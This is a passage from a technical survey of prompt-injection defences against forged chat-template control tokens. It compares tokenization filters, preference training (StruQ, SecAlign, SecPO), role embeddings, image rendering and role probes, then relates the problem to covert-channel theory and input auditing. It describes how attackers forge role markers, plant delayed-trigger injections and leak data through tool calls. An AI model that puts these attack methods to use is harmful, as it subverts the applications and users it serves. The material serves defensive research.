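The default tokenizer does badly because a model copying a marker generates the real control token, which can end its reply. Nameless tokenization raises overall accuracy from 8.5% to 59.9%. Masking and escaping do slightly better than nameless tokenization at redaction, probably because the filter has already altered the markers.

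On ordinary tasks without attacks, nameless tokenization produced the same token sequence as the default tokenizer, so it did not degrade performance. The tests showed that filters damage text full of markers, but the test blocks were artificial, and most users rarely send such text. The damage matters most to programmers, who paste logs and chat templates into assistants.

### Effects on forged messages

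The next table adds the three filters to Yang and colleagues' comparison of forgeries with identifiers (the default) and without them (nameless tokenization). It shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded when the system message only described the task. The tool-result row covers the two models whose templates have a tool role.

| Attack | Default | Stripping | Masking | Escaping | Nameless |
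|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request without markers | 62.5 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Forged user message | 99.9 | 74.6 | 77.8 | 94.7 | 92.8 |
| Forged system message | 46.9 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 59.7 | 68.0 |
| Forged tool result | 33.1 | 34.0 | 64.4 | 23.8 | 7.4 |

Nameless tokenization worked best against forged tool results, although nearly all of that improvement was on Qwen3.8-27B. Stripping and masking worked better against forged user messages because they also remove the text that looks like a boundary.

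Nameless tokenization raised the success rate of forged system messages from 46.9% to 68.0%, and the three filters raised it too. Yang and colleagues point out that without real boundaries, the attacker's text stays inside the user message that the model is answering, which would explain why all four methods had the same effect. An operator who adopts any of them still has to test how the model behaves.

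The methods helped more when the system message told the model to treat the user message as data. The published success rates for forged user messages averaged 70% across the five models with the default tokenizer, and between 38% and 47% with each of the four methods.

In Zhan and colleagues' tests, attackers who adapted to the removal of identifiers recovered much of their success. Their success rate was 81.2% on Qwen3-8B (85.7% without the defence), 92.2% on Llama-3.1-8B (98.0%), 70.4% on GLM-4.5 (72.0%) and 72.6% on Seed-OSS-36B (84.8%).

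### Training the model to ignore instructions in data

Separate encoding does not stop the model from following instructions written in ordinary text, so other defences change the model itself. StruQ combines both approaches. It separates the instruction from the data with reserved tokens and filters the written forms of those tokens out of the data. Its developers then train a base model on some examples with harmless data and others whose data contain an extra instruction, which the correct response ignores.

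In tests by Chen and colleagues, StruQ reduced the success rate of every hand-written attack to below 2%, with little or no loss of quality. It was less effective against automated attacks. On a Llama model, it reduced the success rate from 97% to 9% when another language model wrote and refined the injection, but only to 58% when the attacker used the model's internal gradients to choose the tokens. *May I have your Attention?* (2025), a study of attacks on such defences, gives a similar figure of about 60% for the gradient method.

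SecAlign, a later method from some of the same researchers, trains a model to prefer one response over another. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) builds a training example by inserting an instruction from another example into the data of a harmless prompt. The undefended model's response to the original prompt becomes the preferred answer, and its response to the inserted instruction becomes the rejected one. The defended model takes no more compute to run than the original.

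Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, identify a flaw in this training. Let x be the harmless prompt and x′ the same prompt with an injection. Let g be the preferred response and b the rejected one. If p is the model in training and p₀ the undefended model, SecAlign minimises

−log σ(β·m), where m = log [p(g|x′) / p₀(g|x′)] − log [p(b|x′) / p₀(b|x′)].

The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed weight. The loss falls as the new model raises the probability of g relative to b, compared with the undefended model. Dividing by p₀ keeps the new model close to the undefended one, which protects its general abilities. But the formula compares the two models on x′, the prompt with the injection, so it also keeps the new model close to the insecure behaviour that the training is supposed to correct.

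An ideal model would ignore the injection in x′ and would answer x exactly as the undefended model does, so its probabilities for x′ would equal p₀(·|x). The researchers can calculate these because they create x′ by adding an injection to the harmless prompt x. SecPO replaces p₀(·|x′) with p₀(·|x) and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged, so training gives more weight to examples where the injection strongly affected the undefended model.

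Chen and colleagues also train against stronger attacks. For each example, another model proposes eight injections in each of 30 rounds, and they train on the most effective of the 240. The table compares three versions of Qwen3.6-27B. In these AgentDojo tests, an attack counts as successful if the agent calls the attacker's tool.

| Test | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attack | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
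| AgentDojo, up to 800 adaptive attempts per case | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTaP, a set of 1,838 harder agent cases | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |

Meta-SecAlign looked almost perfect against the fixed attack but hardly helped when attackers could keep trying. SecPO's advantage is large, but the adaptive AgentDojo result comes from only 80 cases, and the attacker succeeded in about seven of them. The researchers turned off the model's reasoning, and in every AgentDojo test the software also repeated the user's request after the tool output.

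Full training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 18 hours on 16 high-end GPUs. The team then reused the stored attacks to train the larger Qwen model in seven hours on eight GPUs, and released the attacks for others to use.

Preference training does not replace separate encoding. SecPO puts untrusted data in its own message role and assumes the software prevents text from escaping that role. Zhan and colleagues suggest applying their fixed-text comparison to models trained with StruQ or SecAlign, which would show whether the training also weakens the effect of a real identifier.

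These methods may also miss instructions that take effect later. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes injections that tell the model to wait for a particular event. In 2,002 AgentDojo runs, a 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model resisted every immediate injection, but 11.8% of the delayed ones succeeded. The successful injections all took effect on a later turn, after a harmless message from the real user. By then the instruction was part of the conversation history, and the newest message came from a trusted source.

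### Labelling every token

Another group of defences labels each token with its source, so that the model doesn't have to infer the source from a marker that may be hundreds of tokens away. With role embeddings, the software assigns a role number to every token and adds a vector for that role to the token's own input vector. If token k has identifier iₖ and role rₖ, the model receives E[iₖ] + S[rₖ], where E is the usual table of token vectors and S is a second table with one row per role. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) describes an early version, Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE), in which the roles might be system, user, data and output.

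An attacker who controls only text cannot choose the role number, but this protection depends on where the software gets it. If the software reads the role from control tokens in the finished sequence, a forged identifier could change the role number too.

ASIDE, a related design, gives the same word different input vectors in instructions and in data. Yang and colleagues compared ISE and ASIDE with an ordinary model from the same training run. In each cell, the first figure is for the default tokenizer and the second for nameless tokenization.

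| Test | No role information | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attacks | 86.1% → 86.1% | 85.1% → 85.5% | 74.7% → 74.7% |
| Attack with lookalike markers | 74.0% → 74.0% | 5.4% → 5.4% | 0.3% → 0.3% |
| Forged user message | 61.1% → 60.8% | 26.0% → 2.0% | 0.0% → 0.3% |
| Forged system message | 98.0% → 66.6% | 20.6% → 63.2% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

ASIDE stopped nearly all attacks but lowered accuracy by 11.4 percentage points. ISE lowered it by about one point and resisted lookalike markers well. Yang and colleagues conclude that nameless tokenization adds nothing once a model has had such training. This is true of ASIDE, but their own figures show that adding it to ISE almost stopped forged user messages from working and made forged system messages three times as successful. Developers should therefore test these defences together before deploying the combination.

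Every token a model receives has a position number, and these numbers normally run without a break from one message to the next. Wang and colleagues, who found that Llama relied on position as a shortcut, proposed leaving a gap in the numbering at each role boundary. Position gaps add no tokens, and message text cannot create them. Like role embeddings, they require further training, so customers of a hosted model cannot add them themselves. Edelman and colleagues note that the studies proposing role embeddings and position gaps report better resistance to injection but did not test forged special tokens. Position gaps have still not been tested against such tokens.

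### Turning untrusted text into an image

Models that accept images can usually read text in them, but they are less likely to follow an instruction in an image than one given as text. Zhang and colleagues gave six models two conflicting instructions, one as text and one in an image. The models followed the text instruction between two and 300 times as often as the image instruction. Each model could follow an instruction in an image when it was the only one, so poor reading does not explain the difference.

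The Pictionary defence converts every tool result into an image of black text on a white background. System and user messages stay as text. Because the untrusted text never passes through the tokenizer, a control-token string in it cannot become a reserved token ID.

Zhang and colleagues tested this against seven fixed attacks and then, in an adaptive test on AgentDojo's banking tasks, against a collection of attacks from two automated methods and seven human experts. The attacker won a case if any attack in the collection worked. The experts spent 144 hours on their attacks, at a cost of about $20,000.

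| Model | Fixed attacks, text → image | Adaptive attacks, text → image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 14.3% → 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% → 0.0% | 19.0% → 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% → 0.8% | 97.6% → 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% → 7.7% | 83.3% → 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% → 12.3% | 77.8% → 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% → 49.2% | 100.0% → 97.8% |

The benefit ranges from very large on Claude Haiku 4.5 to almost none on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The two models that were already hardest to attack also gained little. The Claude Haiku 4.5 results again show how much fixed attacks can understate a model's vulnerability, since they succeeded in only 1.5% of cases with ordinary text, while the adaptive collection succeeded in 97.6%.

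Converting text to images reduced performance only slightly on most tasks. On a customer-service benchmark, the success rate fell by one to two percentage points. Programming was harder, because a single misread character can ruin an edit. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 10 and 9 percentage points fewer coding tasks, though Kimi-K2.6 solved as many as before. An image costs much more to process than the text it replaces, but the total cost of a request never more than doubled, because most of a typical agent's input is system text and tool descriptions, which remain as text.

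The protection may not last. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the training that turns a base model into an assistant, which teaches the model to follow instructions almost entirely through text. When they trained three models on harmless instructions in images, the success rate of attacks through images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. Companies that train agents to operate computers from screenshots may weaken the defence in the same way. The defence also doesn't protect against attacks in content that arrives as an image, such as a scanned document.

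### Detecting role confusion inside the model

A serving system builds the prompt, so it has the true role of every message. If it could also measure which role the model assigns to each passage, it could flag any mismatch. Asking the model who wrote a passage is not reliable enough, because an attacker can add an instruction about how to answer. In a test by Edelman and colleagues, such an instruction lowered detection from 100% to 0% on Gemma 4 31B and to 25% on Qwen3.5-27B.

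The researchers trained linear role probes to estimate whether each token belongs to a tool result. The training conversations had correct control tokens, but their messages contained only random tokens and no injections, so the probes could learn nothing from writing style. In use, the software scores each tool result by its most suspicious token, so an attacker cannot lower the score by adding harmless text.

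On both models, the probes detected more than 99% of the injections with no false alarms. They also detected every injection that included the instruction about how to answer. Probes modelled on those of Ye and colleagues did clearly worse, as did classifiers trained directly on examples of injections.

The test has three limits. It counted only injections that had fooled the model at least once in eight attempts, which is reasonable for a detector meant to catch successful attacks. It used about 2,150 clean examples, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, which would mean a few false alarms a day for an agent that reads thousands of pages daily. The injections were new to the probes but were not written by attackers trying to evade detection. By design, the probes also miss any injection that does not impersonate another role.

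Gupta and Tembey got much weaker results for five other methods of reading a model's internal state. They put 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts into the same template, so a detector could not score well by recognising the format. The table shows how often an attack scored higher than a harmless prompt, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | What it reads | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|---|
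| PIShield | Signs that an injection is present | 0.793 | 0.935 |
| Exposure probe | Signs that the agent has read an injection | 0.836 | 0.683 |
| J-Lens | Concepts the model could put into words | 0.811 | 0.711 |
| Attention Tracker | Attention moving away from the user's task | 0.794 | 0.707 |
| Role probe | Resemblance to system text | 0.707 | 0.770 |

No method was best on both models. The exposure probe ranked first on Qwen and last on Gemma. PIShield was better at detecting failed attacks than successful ones, scoring 0.898 and 0.637 respectively on Qwen. Obvious injections may be easy both to detect and for the model to refuse, so a good overall score can hide poor detection of the attacks that succeed.

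The two October 2026 studies do not directly contradict each other. Gupta and Tembey included failed attacks and many attacks that did not impersonate a role, and they adapted their role probe from an earlier method that Edelman and colleagues also found weak. Their concern about format still applies to detectors in general. They cite a case study in which the length, position and appearance of the text could explain a detector's near-perfect score. Training on random tokens removes some of these cues, but neither study tested the random-token probes on prompts with matched templates.

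## Covert channels, masking and forged control tokens

Since the 1970s, security researchers have studied how information can leave a system by routes its designers did not plan, some of which they call covert channels. A web page that produces a message boundary superficially resembles a covert channel, and how it is classified affects the choice of defence. Engineers deal with a covert channel by removing a shared resource or reducing how much information the channel can carry, whereas most defences against forged markers try to keep one party's text from passing as another's.

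### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) describes a customer program that gives data to a service program owned by someone else. For example, a company might send its payroll through another firm's tax calculator. Operating systems of the time could already stop the service from reading anything the customer had not given it. The service could still do its job badly, which would leave wrong results as evidence, or pass the customer's data to its owner, usually without leaving any sign. The confinement problem is how to prevent such leaks from any program, however it is written.

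Some of Lampson's examples are obvious. The service can remember the data until its owner calls it, write them to a file that the owner can read, or send the owner a message. It can also signal by opening and closing a file that the owner's program keeps trying to open. The owner learns one bit from each attempt, depending on whether the file is free.

The bill is a less obvious route. The owner needs a copy to charge for the service, and the service can encode data in the amount. If the price can be any whole-cent amount from $10.00 to $10.99, the choice among 100 amounts carries log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, enough to identify one employee out of 100.

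The service can also signal through the load it puts on the computer. It alternates between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and a program running at the same time detects the changes in speed. Other programs add noise, but as long as the service affects performance at all, a suitable code can get the message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

Lampson sorts these routes into three kinds of channel.

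| Channel | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Storage managed by the operating system that the service can write and an unconfined program can read | Files and file locks |
| Legitimate | A channel that the service uses as part of its job | The bill |
| Covert | A path not intended for information transfer at all | The service's effect on system load |

### Masking and enforcement

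Forbidding the service to call any other program would prevent leaks, but Lampson calls this rule impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can carry information. He leaves storage channels to the operating system, which can block them by fairly simple means once its designers have found them all. For legitimate and covert channels he proposes masking, the rule that a confined program must let its caller determine all its inputs into them.

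"Inputs" here means what the confined program puts into a channel, such as the amount on the bill or the load on the processor. The word does not refer to the data that the customer gives the service. (Lampson's masking is also unrelated to the filter of the same name in "Keeping control tokens and content apart", which replaces markers with placeholders.)

To mask the bill, the customer calculates it from the vendor's published prices, and the service may refuse the job if it disagrees with the amount. The owner then learns from the bill only what the customer's calculation reveals. Industrial purchase orders work this way, though Lampson admits that letting customers write their own bills seems absurd at first.

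System load needs a further rule, because the customer can specify what the load should look like but cannot control it. Under this rule, which Lampson calls "enforcement", the operating system must make the service's input to covert channels match the caller's specification. It might slow the service down or add unnecessary disk accesses. Enforcement can use a lot of computing resources, so a customer who can tolerate some leakage may prefer to limit a covert channel's capacity ("What an input audit should cover" gives the limits that the US government later suggested).

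Masking fails if the customer cannot calculate the bill. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) considers a customer who can judge only whether a bill is roughly plausible. That customer can still limit how many bits leak, but Schroeder de Witt argues, on theoretical grounds, that this limit is a poor guide to the harm when the service and its owner are capable AI agents. Both can work out which fact would be most damaging, such as whether someone has a particular diagnosis, and a single bit is enough to reveal it.

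### Definitions based on policy

Lampson had defined covert channels by what a path was for, but the US Department of Defense (1985) defined them as channels that let a process transfer information "in a manner that violates the system's security policy". This definition appears in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a standard for rating the security of computer systems.

The change moved some of Lampson's examples into other categories. The standard divides covert channels into storage and timing channels, so a file lock, which Lampson had kept separate, now counts as a covert channel. According to Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, specialists now treat misuse of Lampson's legitimate channels as information hiding, in which two parties may talk but rules restrict what they may say. The sender hides forbidden content inside permitted content, for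 example in tiny changes to the colours of a picture.

Invisible text in a model's reply fits this description, because a reply is supposed to carry information to the user, and hiding data in it resembles encoding data in the bill. Under the 1985 definition, the invisible text could also be a covert channel if the policy forbids that data from leaving the system.

*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) explains how to apply the standard and lists five definitions of a covert channel. Under the last definition, which makes the idea of a policy violation precise, a possible communication between two parties in a real system is covert if and only if the policy model forbids any communication between them.

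Users and their programs must also be unable to waive the policy. If users may share their data as they wish, a malicious program acting for a user can release the data through ordinary requests, so there is no point in searching for covert channels.

The University of Texas at Austin course slides *Policies and Channels* call the policy-based approach "too broad to be useful". They return to a definition closer to Lampson's, in which a covert channel is a path between parties that uses system resources not designed for communication.

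### When the danger comes from the input

Lampson was concerned with secrecy, where the danger is that confidential data will flow out. Gligor points out that covert channels matter equally for integrity, where the danger is that untrusted input will flow into a trusted process. His example is an application that prints signed cheques:

1. A trusted user starts the application, which contains hidden malicious code.
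2. The code sends a message to a program run by a less trusted user. The policy permits messages in this direction.
3. The less trusted program sends input back through a covert channel, which the policy forbids.
4. The application prints cheques according to that input.

The integrity version can be compared with prompts. In the museum example, the tourism page is an untrusted source and the assistant is a trusted process that can use tools. If the page forges a message boundary, outside text gains influence that it should not have. This reverses the direction of Lampson's leak, because the instruction flows in and no data needs to flow out. The cheque application also contains code that waits for the forbidden input, whereas nothing in the museum's model cooperates with the tourism site.

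Calling forged control text an "unmasked input" extends Lampson's term. He used masking for what a confined program puts into its channels, and his note does not discuss outsiders who supply text to a trusted program. In the extended sense, the channel is the prompt's control layer (its control tokens and role headers), and the application is the responsible caller. An unmasked input is outside text that reaches this layer without the application determining it. A lookalike marker that stays as ordinary tokens is not an unmasked input, even if it misleads the model.

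Lampson's original problem applies more directly to agents when an injection makes them leak data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up a user's account number and then reads an email from an attacker. The email tells the agent to fetch a web address that includes the number. The number then leaks through the fetching tool, which is a legitimate channel like the bill in Lampson's example.

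### Is a forged control token a covert channel?

Lampson defines covert channels as paths not intended for communication, so a forged role marker is not one. Developers add control tokens to a vocabulary to tell the model where messages start and who sent them. A forged role marker uses them for the same purpose, but the wrong party wrote it. System load, by contrast, can be a covert channel because nobody designed it to carry messages.

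Using the forged marker violates a policy if the application has a rule that only the template may mark roles. Most developers probably assume such a rule, but a default tokenizer does not enforce it. OpenAI's Model Spec gives web pages no authority by default, but only the model's training upholds that. Under Gligor's precise definition, a channel between two parties is covert only if the policy forbids all communication between them. The assistant is supposed to read the tourism page, so the forged marker is not covert if the page and the assistant are the two parties.

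Neither Lampson nor the Department of Defense includes concealment in the definition of a covert channel. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, a document about an early time-sharing system, comes closer by defining it as a channel that passes information "in a non-obvious way". Some recent work on agents uses "covert" more loosely. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026), for example, applies the word to successful injections that the agent's final answer does not reveal.

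Anyone who opens the tourism page's source can see a forged marker, but Zhan and colleagues note that a text log does not show how the tokenizer encoded it. An operator can see the encoding only by recording token identifiers.

The next table applies the same questions to a forged role marker and four related cases.

| Case | Path intended for communication? | Policy violated? | Hidden from whom? | Better description |
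|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged role marker | Yes, but only for the template's use | Yes, if only the template may mark roles | Operators who log only text | Misuse of a control channel |
| Invisible instruction | Yes, as message text | Yes, if outside text has no authority | People who read the page | Information hiding |
| Altered template | Yes, as a system message | The deployer's intentions, though the software works as written | Users, and deployers who do not inspect the file | Tampering with the specification |
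| Plain-language injection | Yes, as message text | Yes, if outside text has no authority | Nobody who reads the page | Misuse of a data channel |
| Data leaked through response timing | No | Yes, if prompts must stay private | The person whose prompt leaks | Side channel |

An invisible instruction best matches the everyday meaning of "covert", because a human reviewer cannot see it. However, its characters travel inside ordinary message text, which is meant to carry information. Millen's description of information hiding therefore fits better than "covert channel", since the site may send text to the assistant but should not send it orders. A plain-language injection takes the same path but hides nothing.

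An altered template is part of the application's own software and puts the attacker's instruction ahead of the deployer's system prompt, so the attacker doesn't have to get outside text past the application. Fogel and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary injection because the instruction is never part of the data. In Lampson's example, it would be like secretly changing the price list, so that the customer still determined every bill but used the attacker's figures.

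### Leaks through response timing

Response timing is the only one of the five cases where nobody intended the path to carry the information. To save computation, model providers often store intermediate results for the start of recent prompts. When a new request starts with the same text, the provider reuses those results and the first token of the reply arrives sooner. *CacheProbe* (2026) explains how an attacker can send guesses, measure the delay for each, and reconstruct another customer's stored prompt piece by piece.

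Encryption does not prevent every leak of this kind. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack that classifies the topic of a prompt from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets in the streamed reply.

These paths meet Lampson's test for a covert channel, but unlike in his example, nobody is deliberately sending the data. In that example, a service varies the system load to signal to its owner, and the 1985 standard likewise describes a timing channel as one process signalling to another. A model provider does not intend to reveal its customers' prompts, and security researchers usually call such an unintentional leak a side channel.

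The defences nonetheless resemble Lampson's. According to *Mirage* (2026), giving each user a separate cache prevents users from affecting one another's response times, but loses the computation saved by sharing prompt beginnings. *Mirage* instead keeps the shared cache and disguises response times when requests for a cached beginning look like probing. Altering what an observer can measure is a form of enforcement, and doing so only in suspicious cases reduces the overhead.

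### Misuse of a legitimate control channel

The 1985 standard's concept of a trusted path describes role markers better than "covert channel" does. A trusted path lets a person at a terminal communicate directly with the security-critical part of the system, and untrusted software cannot imitate it. Without one, a malicious program could draw a fake login screen and collect passwords. The Department of Defense required this path to be "unmistakably distinguishable from other paths" in systems that received its higher ratings.

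Role markers are similar to a trusted path between the application and the model. They identify which text comes from the system or the user, and they are useful only if outsiders cannot imitate them. A default tokenizer does not prevent this imitation. The parallel is imperfect because a trusted path connects a person to a system, whereas role markers come from a template, which is a program, and the model has no fixed rule for obeying them.

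CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, uses the term "in-band signalling" for networks that mix control signals with the content they carry. The payphone whistle is the best-known example. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, writes that AT&T could change its tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but could not fix the general problem while data and control shared a channel. Changing the spelling of a model's markers would leave the same problem in place.

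Forged templates like those of Chang and colleagues work by giving text false authority, and they would still work if everyone could see them.

### The strongest case for calling it covert

The argument against the covert classification depends on treating the assistant as a single party that may read the tourism page. One could instead treat the control layer as a separate party. The policy lets the page supply content to the model but forbids it to send anything to the control layer. Under this view, a forged marker passes between two parties that are not allowed to communicate, which satisfies Gligor's precise definition. The tokenizer's lookup of special tokens makes the transfer possible, much as a shared file lock does in Lampson's example.

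Other definitions support this view. One of the five definitions in Gligor's guide covers channels that use "entities not normally viewed as data objects" to transfer information. Control tokens fit this wording well, because engineers think of them as structure and do not expect a web page to supply them. The definition in *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the 1985 standard, also starts with "any communication channel" and makes no exception for channels with a legitimate use.

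This position is consistent for forged markers that become reserved identifiers, but it does not extend to lookalike markers or plain-language injections, which never enter the control layer. It also leaves out what made Lampson's covert channels hard to find. Designers have to search for the ways one program's load might affect another, whereas control tokens are listed in the tokenizer's files.

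The best reason to prefer "misuse of a control channel" is that the two classifications suggest different remedies. Reducing a channel's capacity slows a leak, but a prompt injection needs little capacity. The forged block in Zhan and colleagues' main experiment used four control tokens. A capacity limit would have to be close to zero to stop such attacks, and an application can achieve zero by encoding message text separately.

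Even on the opposing view, a forged marker would be a channel that developers should remove. Gligor distinguishes channels that exist whenever programs share hardware from those that a redesign could remove, sometimes at the expense of compatibility or performance. He calls a channel "unjustifiable" only if developers should eliminate it by changing the design. In Yang and colleagues' tests, separate encoding did not change token sequences on ordinary tasks, so forged markers seem to be unjustifiable in this sense.

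### What masking would require of an application

An application that masked its control layer would have to determine everything in it:

- **Control tokens and role headers.** Only the template may write them, and no message text may produce a reserved identifier.
- **The role of each message.** The application assigns it from its own record of where the text came from.
- **The template and the tokenizer.** The application uses only versions that its developers have approved.
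- **Control tokens that the model generates.** The serving software needs a rule for each one.

The encoder and the serving software can enforce these requirements, as the operating system does in Lampson's scheme. Nothing equivalent controls how the model interprets ordinary text, so a plain-language injection can succeed even when the application has masked the control layer perfectly.

Masking the content as well would mean the application determined every word of the page, so there would be no reason to fetch it. Dongol makes a related point about noninterference, the classical rule that nothing an observer sees may depend on secret data. In his example, an assistant sends the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. The user wants this disclosure, but noninterference forbids it.

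He proposes a weaker standard called relative security, which compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and tool restrictions but whose model never follows instructions in outside text. The real agent is secure if an attacker using an injection can distinguish only those secrets that they could also distinguish by giving some input to the reference agent. An injection that exposes the calendar doesn't violate this standard, because an ordinary meeting request would have exposed it too, but an injection that also exposes a password-reset code does.

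Dongol proves that an agent can meet this standard if, when it first reads outside text, it permanently gives up every tool an injection could call. It must do so immediately, because if it reads an email and gives up its sending tool one step later, an injection can send a message in between. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call, that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing. It also requires a plan made before the agent reads anything untrusted. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the museum's assistant, whose model chooses each tool call as it goes.

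Another approach is to track where every piece of data came from. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) designed a programming language for agents in which each value carries a label and every step of the program passes the labels on. They proved a form of noninterference for the whole language, including agents that write code. One version of the theorem holds even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. The proofs cover the program that calls the model, so developers would have to build their agents in this language to get the guarantee.

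An agent can also mask what it sends, which is closer to Lampson's original use. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves the exact text of each reply, and the agent may send only that text, once. An injection then tells the agent to send a private value. The agent's software blocks the message unless the private value happens to equal the approved reply, in which case the reply goes out one step early.

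The attacker receives the same message in both cases, so approval masks the legitimate channel. But an attacker who can time the reply learns whether the reply matches the private value. Holding every reply until its planned time would probably stop this leak, but it would add the kind of delay that Lampson expected enforcement to impose.

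## What an input audit should cover

An application that masks its control layer determines every control token in the prompt. An input audit checks this by recording the model's input in enough detail to establish what the model read and where each part came from. Operators also have to decide how much of that input to check, because an audit can check control tokens exactly but not persuasive sentences.

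### Why a text log is not enough

The fixed-bytes experiment showed that the same text can be much more dangerous with reserved identifiers than without them, but a text log is identical in both cases. Zhan and colleagues recommend that studies of template attacks report token identifiers alongside the text, and operators have the same reason to log them.

A text log can also be misleading when the text itself isn't forged. In NVIDIA's example, an altered vocabulary file maps "deny" to 3499, the token ID the model learned as "allow", instead of 9772. The model therefore receives the token for "allow" while the log still contains "deny".

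A log of the identifiers would contain the wrong number, but an investigator would also need the original vocabulary file to notice the error. In the altered file, both words have the number 3499, so software may convert that number back to either word.

When a model accepts only text, a request normally contributes only identifiers, in order, to the input. For images, the software replaces placeholders with vectors, so the audit also has to keep the image. Some engines accept input vectors directly, and a log of identifiers would not show what the model received that way. Zhan and colleagues used this feature in vLLM for their vector replacements. An operator who doesn't need it should block outsiders from using it.

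### What to record at each stage

Text changes form several times between a web page and the model, and each form settles a different question.

| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Original bytes of each text | What the outsider sent | What the filters removed or changed |
| Text after filtering and normalisation | What the application passed on | What the page contained before |
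| Rendered prompt | What the template added, dropped or misplaced | Which markers became control tokens |
| Final token identifiers | What the model received | Who supplied each token |
| Source of each passage | Who wrote it and how it arrived | Whether the model treated it accordingly |
| Versions and hashes of the template, tokenizer and engine | Which software built the sequence | Whether that software was safe |

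The first two records, the original text and the filtered text, are useful mainly as a pair. An auditor needs the original to see that a page contained a hidden sentence, and the filtered text to see whether that sentence got through the filter. The log should store text as bytes or code points, because an auditor could miss invisible characters in a viewer that doesn't display them.

The rendered prompt would have shown the missing assistant header in vLLM's Kimi K2 test, and it would also show a hidden instruction from an altered template. The software should copy the token identifiers just before the engine runs the model, because an earlier copy would miss any later changes.

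A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and in practice it changes whenever the file does. It is better evidence than a version number, since someone can alter a vocabulary file without updating the number.

The source of a passage is the easiest record to lose, because it disappears when the template joins the messages. The application therefore has to label text with its source when the text arrives and keep that label through tokenization. The label has to include at least the web address or tool, the time of retrieval and the role.

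A tokenizer may merge the last characters of a page with the template's next characters into a single token, which then has two sources. Encoding each passage separately avoids this. Using 120 test prompts for each of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, Zhan and colleagues found that separate encoding added at most one token when the text contained no split markers.

The audit should also cover the token identifiers the model outputs. A model can write a control token itself, as GPT-4 did for Carlini, and its output becomes part of the input on the next turn. Operators can't rely on rerunning a prompt to recover a lost reply. When Zhan and colleagues ran identical prompts repeatedly with sampling switched off, between 0.8% and 23.7% of individual outcomes changed, depending on the model and condition. The serving engine groups requests into batches, which changes the order of its arithmetic and can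 change which token the model picks when the top candidates score almost equally.

### Checks that need no judgement

With identifiers and sources on record, the main check is short. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the final identifiers, let s(k) be the source of token k, and let C be the set of all control tokens. The application has failed to mask its control layer if, for any position k,

xₖ ∈ C and s(k) = outside text.

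The check is reliable only if s and C are correct. The values of s have to come from the application's own records, because an audit that inferred sources from the role markers in the finished sequence would accept a forged marker as genuine. C has to be drawn from the full vocabulary. A list limited to tokens declared special would omit Qwen3's tool-result markers, and a list limited to high token IDs would omit some of Kimi-K2's tool-protocol markers.

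Before each experiment, Zhan and colleagues ran a set of checks on every prompt. Three of them would work equally well in a live system with separate encoding:

1. Decoding the identifiers gives back exactly the intended text. This catches an encoder that silently drops spaces, accents or emojis.
2. The outside text contains no reserved identifier.
3. The tokens before and after the outside text stay the same, whatever that text contains.

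An operator whose software can't label individual tokens can instead render the conversation with harmless placeholders in place of the messages, list the control tokens the template wrote, and compare that list with the control tokens in the real sequence. Any extra control token came from a message. Only counting message-start and message-end tokens is a weaker check. In the museum example, the prompt normally has one more message-start token than message-end tokens because the last message is unfinished, but a forgery that adds one of each keeps that difference the same.

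### Criteria from covert channel auditing

Security engineers had a similar problem with covert channels. Gligor's 1993 *Covert Channel Analysis Guideline* sets out what an audit of these channels has to achieve. The records must allow auditors to identify each use of a channel, or at least of a type of channel, along with its sender and receiver. Nobody must be able to use a channel without being detected. The audit must also avoid false detections, which would make misuse impossible to distinguish from harmless activity.

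Operating system auditors often could not tell the senders on a covert channel from the receivers, or either from people doing ordinary work. The same system call could change a shared variable or read it, depending on its arguments and the state of the machine, and several channels could use the same call. Standard audit records held the names of processes and objects, their security levels, and the type and outcome of each event, but had no field for the variable that carried the signal. A prompt log that holds only the text, the time and the user's account has a comparable gap, because it has no field for the token identifiers.

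Gligor recommends four features for audit software, and each has a counterpart for prompts.

| Feature in the 1993 guide | Counterpart for prompts |
|---|---|
| Record the variable that carries the signal | Record the final identifiers as well as the text |
| Cover every path by which a program can change or read it | Cover user messages, tool results, tool descriptions, saved history, template options and model output |
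| Identify senders and receivers unambiguously | Record the source of each passage, and the model and session that received it |
| Leave no way around the audit while it is on | Check the sequence after the last program that can change it |

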